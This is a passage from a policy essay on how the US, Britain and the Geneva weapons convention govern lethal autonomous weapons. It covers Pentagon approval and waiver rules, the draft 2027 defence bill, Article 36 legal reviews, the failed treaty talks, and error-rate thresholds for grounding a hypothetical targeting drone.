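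Congress now requires the defense secretary to notify its defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, according to AGORA's database copy of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver is expected to last. It must be unclassified, although the secretary can add a classified annex. Until the end of 2029, the secretary must also report to Congress each year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

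These rules let legislators ask questions, but not in time to stop a bad decision. If the army used the drone in the first week of a war, the notice could arrive three weeks later.

### What "appropriate" human judgment means

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Pentagon officials sometimes describe this as if it kept a human in the loop. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

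That is wrong if "in the loop" means approving each attack, because the directive includes a procedure for authorizing weapons that attack without anyone's approval. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment means broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgment varies between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

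The flexibility is defensible, because the level of human judgment that makes a missile interceptor acceptable at sea would be far too low for a drone searching a market. But somebody has to define the word for each weapon, and the three officials don't have to publish their definition. For the valley drone, they could require in writing that a commander approve the area within thirty minutes of seeing it and that the drone fly for no more than fifteen minutes. Anyone investigating a wrongful attack could then check whether the commander had complied.

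The directive doesn't state a permitted error rate either. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which implies that such thresholds are possible. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is sensible, but two officials could read the same test report and disagree about whether 1 wrong attack in 1,000 flights was acceptable.

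Outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials have applied these rules. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service, so there is no public list of approvals or refusals.

### The rewrite that President Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on 5 June 2026, orders the update to the directive. It says the Pentagon should adopt AI deliberately and that its AI systems should "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* notes that the memorandum also tells officials to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Given the dispute with Anthropic, the phrase about operational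 authorities may be aimed more at suppliers who limit what the military can do with their models than at weapons that attack the wrong things.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since then, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to its rules. A 2023 law requires the defense secretary to report any modification to the congressional defense committees within 30 days and explain it.

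Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of targeting decisions would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought any policy could be out of date within six months and wanted the military to be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the policy at the Pentagon, was less concerned about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

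Horowitz is right that officers don't want weapons that fail, but a drone can be reliable enough for them and still too dangerous for people who live nearby. Missing a tank endangers soldiers, while mistaking a tractor for a tank endangers civilians. A yearly review is a good idea for software that changes this quickly, but it would be more reassuring if it had to consider what the weapons had hit.

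### The 2027 defence bill and the test office

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The draft would put much of the directive into law and make the existing review process a legal requirement. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee wanted to regulate autonomous weapons rather than prevent them.

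Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon must give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected targets. AI would not be allowed to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

How much these requirements would change depends on when they apply. A person can supervise the valley drone only while its radio link works. If the law requires supervision throughout the flight, the army can't use the drone during jamming, which is when it is most needed. If the drone only has to carry the equipment for supervision, the rule adds little. The instruction to maximise use suggests the looser reading, but a law this important should state which reading applies.

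The records would be a clearer improvement if they survive the drone's explosion. The committee also wanted a central store of reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are particularly useful because they expose dangerous faults without killing anyone.

The draft would also make the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation responsible for ensuring that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The office approves the operational test plans of major programmes and sets standards for collecting data once weapons are in service. The armed services do much of the testing themselves, so the number of test flights need not fall by two-thirds. But fewer people outside the services would be able to notice when a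 test was unrealistically easy, for example because it used only clean tanks in sunny weather.

The House of Representatives passed its version of the bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers. The contents list of U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on deputy directors for the test office, the availability of its annual reports, and an alternative testing route for some programmes. The Senate's general rules for autonomous weapons don't appear in any heading under the titles on procurement and on research and testing. Negotiators may still have kept them, because Congress put last year's rule on waivers in a different title. Both chambers still have to pass the negotiated text, and the president has to sign it.

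Campaigners wanted Congress to go further. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the proposals but found important gaps in how they protect civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress urged legislators to include robust safeguards in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. On reliability, the most useful addition would be a requirement to tell Congress each approved weapon's false positive rate, in a classified annex if necessary.

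### Legal reviews before a weapon enters service

International law also requires a check before use. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The article doesn't specify who should do this or how, and it doesn't require the state to publish the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires legal reviews under its own policy.

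For a rifle, the lawyers mostly need to know what the bullet does to a body and whether a soldier can aim the weapon, because the soldier chooses the targets. For the valley drone, part of that choice is in the software, so the lawyers need the error rates from the tests as well as a description of the warhead. They also need someone who can explain whether those rates are per vehicle or per picture.

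A single verdict of "lawful" would be misleading. If legality depends more on the attack than on the weapon, as Nathan Wood argues, the drone could be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful on a road that school buses use. The words "some or all circumstances" allow a conditional answer, so lawyers could approve the drone for the conditions in its specification and state that the approval covers nothing else. A commander who then sent it out for four hours instead of fifteen minutes would know that nobody had reviewed that use.

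This approach would give commanders more paperwork, and critics could fairly object to that, but a specification for one drone fits on a page. Lawyers would only tell the commander which attacks the evidence covers and would not decide whether to attack, so the objection that they would gain influence over tactics is weaker.

When engineers update the drone's software, for example by retraining it, the old legal review no longer describes the current weapon, and neither do the old test results. Any update that requires a new operational test should therefore also require a lawyer to look at the results. An update that leaves the error rates unchanged on both old and new scenes would need only a short confirmation.

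Britain has ratified the protocol, so its legal reviews are a treaty duty that a defence secretary cannot waive, whereas an American secretary can rewrite Pentagon policy. Military lawyers at the British defence ministry's doctrine centre carry out the reviews. The two countries have similar policies on the human role. Britain's 2022 policy on AI in defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. A British commander, like an American one, could therefore argue that choosing the valley, the quarter of an hour and the model of tank was enough involvement. The American directive specifies more precisely which weapons go to which senior officials, but neither policy sets an error rate at which those officials should refuse a weapon.

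### The Geneva conference

A treaty could set common rules for these national procedures. States led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November 2026 seeking a mandate to negotiate one. They wanted a binding treaty negotiated within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding agreement or were open to it.

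The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a mandate. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons. Stanciuc blames Russia's objections, as does the Guardian, according to Bot Mutiny. These accounts are compatible, because the United States could have opposed a binding treaty without being the state that stopped the talks.

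Russia's legal argument is partly right. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an attack with an autonomous drone just as they do to one with artillery. But those rules don't specify how long such a drone may search, whether someone must be able to recall it, or what tests it must pass before it is used. Most governments at the conference thought the law had not been written with automated targeting in mind, and they have the better case on these details. A treaty could settle them, whereas armies otherwise do so in private.

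The conference ended early on 21 November after an all-night session. Delegates gave their expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an international instrument, but postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended this as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The headline of Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, is probably the fairest short description.

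The experts will start from draft text that calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Red Cross prefers "meaningful human control". Either phrase would be hard to apply to the valley drone without further detail, because its commander chooses the area, time and type of target but cannot intervene during jamming. Supporters of the drone would call that control appropriate to the context, while opponents would say that control ended at launch. Rules that limit duration and area, or require that the weapon can be switched off, would settle the dispute, but they are also the provisions that states with large armed forces have most reason to resist.

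States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did when they banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Nobody could veto the text. But the United States and Russia never joined either treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. A treaty without them could still affect what their allies buy and what manufacturers find it worthwhile to sell, but it would not bind the armies closest to fielding the weapons.

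### When to withdraw a weapon

Whoever approves a weapon is predicting that it will perform about as well in war as it did in tests. Under the directive, the weapon must be monitored after fielding, and users should be able to deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. The directive doesn't specify how many errors should lead them to do so. An army should set that number before the first mission, because officers who have come to depend on a weapon will make excuses for its mistakes.

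Suppose the valley drone completed its 2,995 test flights without a wrong attack, and the army approved it on the basis that it makes no more than 1 wrong attack in 1,000 flights. It enters service in spring and has flown 600 missions by late summer. It attacked a tractor on flights 140, 390 and 600.

Three wrong attacks in 600 flights is 1 in 200, five times the limit. Luck could explain part of that, but if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of three or more wrong attacks in 600 flights would be about 2.3 percent. The field results by themselves are compatible with a true rate from roughly 1 in 970 to 1 in 70. So the army can't be sure how often the drone will make wrong attacks, but it has good reason to think that the test results no longer apply.

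The figure per flight also makes the drone look safer than it is. If only 60 of the 600 flights ended in an attack, then 3 of 60 attacks were wrong, a precision of 95 percent. The drone would also have failed a precision threshold of 97 percent.

Before fielding the drone, the army could have adopted a rule to suspend every drone with the same software after two wrong attacks within the first 355 flights, or three within the first 818. For a drone exactly at the permitted rate, each condition has a 5 percent chance of being met by luck, and the chance of a false alarm from either is about 8 percent. A drone with a true rate of one wrong attack in 200 flights has about an 80 percent chance of triggering the rule by flight 818. In this case, the second attack on a tractor came after flight 355, so it would not have triggered the rule. The third, on flight 600, would have, and the fleet would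 have been grounded.

The rule works much less well if the army doesn't find out what its drones have hit. If it learns of only half the wrong attacks, the chance of catching the 1-in-200 drone within 818 flights falls from 80 percent to about 39 percent. Filming the results is therefore part of the safety system. If the army can't tell what a drone attacked, it should record the case as unresolved, not as a success.

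Investigators should also look at causes, because a pattern can appear long before there are enough errors to show that the error rate is too high. In this example, each tractor was towing a trailer under a tarpaulin. The drone was tested in winter, when farmers had no harvest to move, and its software mistakes the covered trailer for the body of a tank. Two wrong attacks with the same cause should be enough to suspend the drone, whatever its overall error rate. That rule would have grounded it after flight 390, before it attacked the third driver.

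Even without a wrong attack, the army should stop using the drone if conditions move outside those it tested, for example if civilian traffic doubles or the enemy starts hiding tanks under farm tarpaulins. It should also stop if a near miss reveals a fault or if somebody has installed software that the testers never saw. In all these cases the drone may still work well, but the evidence used to approve it is no longer enough to show that.

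A commander could object that grounding the drone leaves only artillery, which may harm more civilians. This objection has merit because Article 57 calls for comparing the feasible options, and a flawed drone can still be the least harmful. If artillery would wrongly hit civilians in 1 mission in 50 and the drone in 1 in 200, the drone would do so a quarter as often. The army could then keep using it under narrower limits, such as only at night or only in places without farms, until engineers have fixed the fault. The officer who wants to keep using it should need written approval from someone outside the unit. That approval should have an end date and be given only after the approver has checked that an operator with a working link could not do the job instead.

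Before the drone returns to full service, the testers would have to try the new software on more than the three tractors. As with the school buses, they would need 299 different tractors of this kind, and no errors, to support a claim that the drone attacks fewer than 1 in 100 of them. They should also repeat the older scenes, in case the software has learned to ignore tarpaulins and now misses tanks. The officials who approved the drone would then have to decide whether the new algorithm differs substantially from the one they approved.

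If the repaired drone fails again, the army should retire it from this task. It might still be useful with an operator who approves each attack, since a person looking at the picture has a good chance of recognising a farm trailer. Under the Pentagon's definitions, it would then be a semi-autonomous weapon, provided the engineers also removed its mode for attacking by itself.
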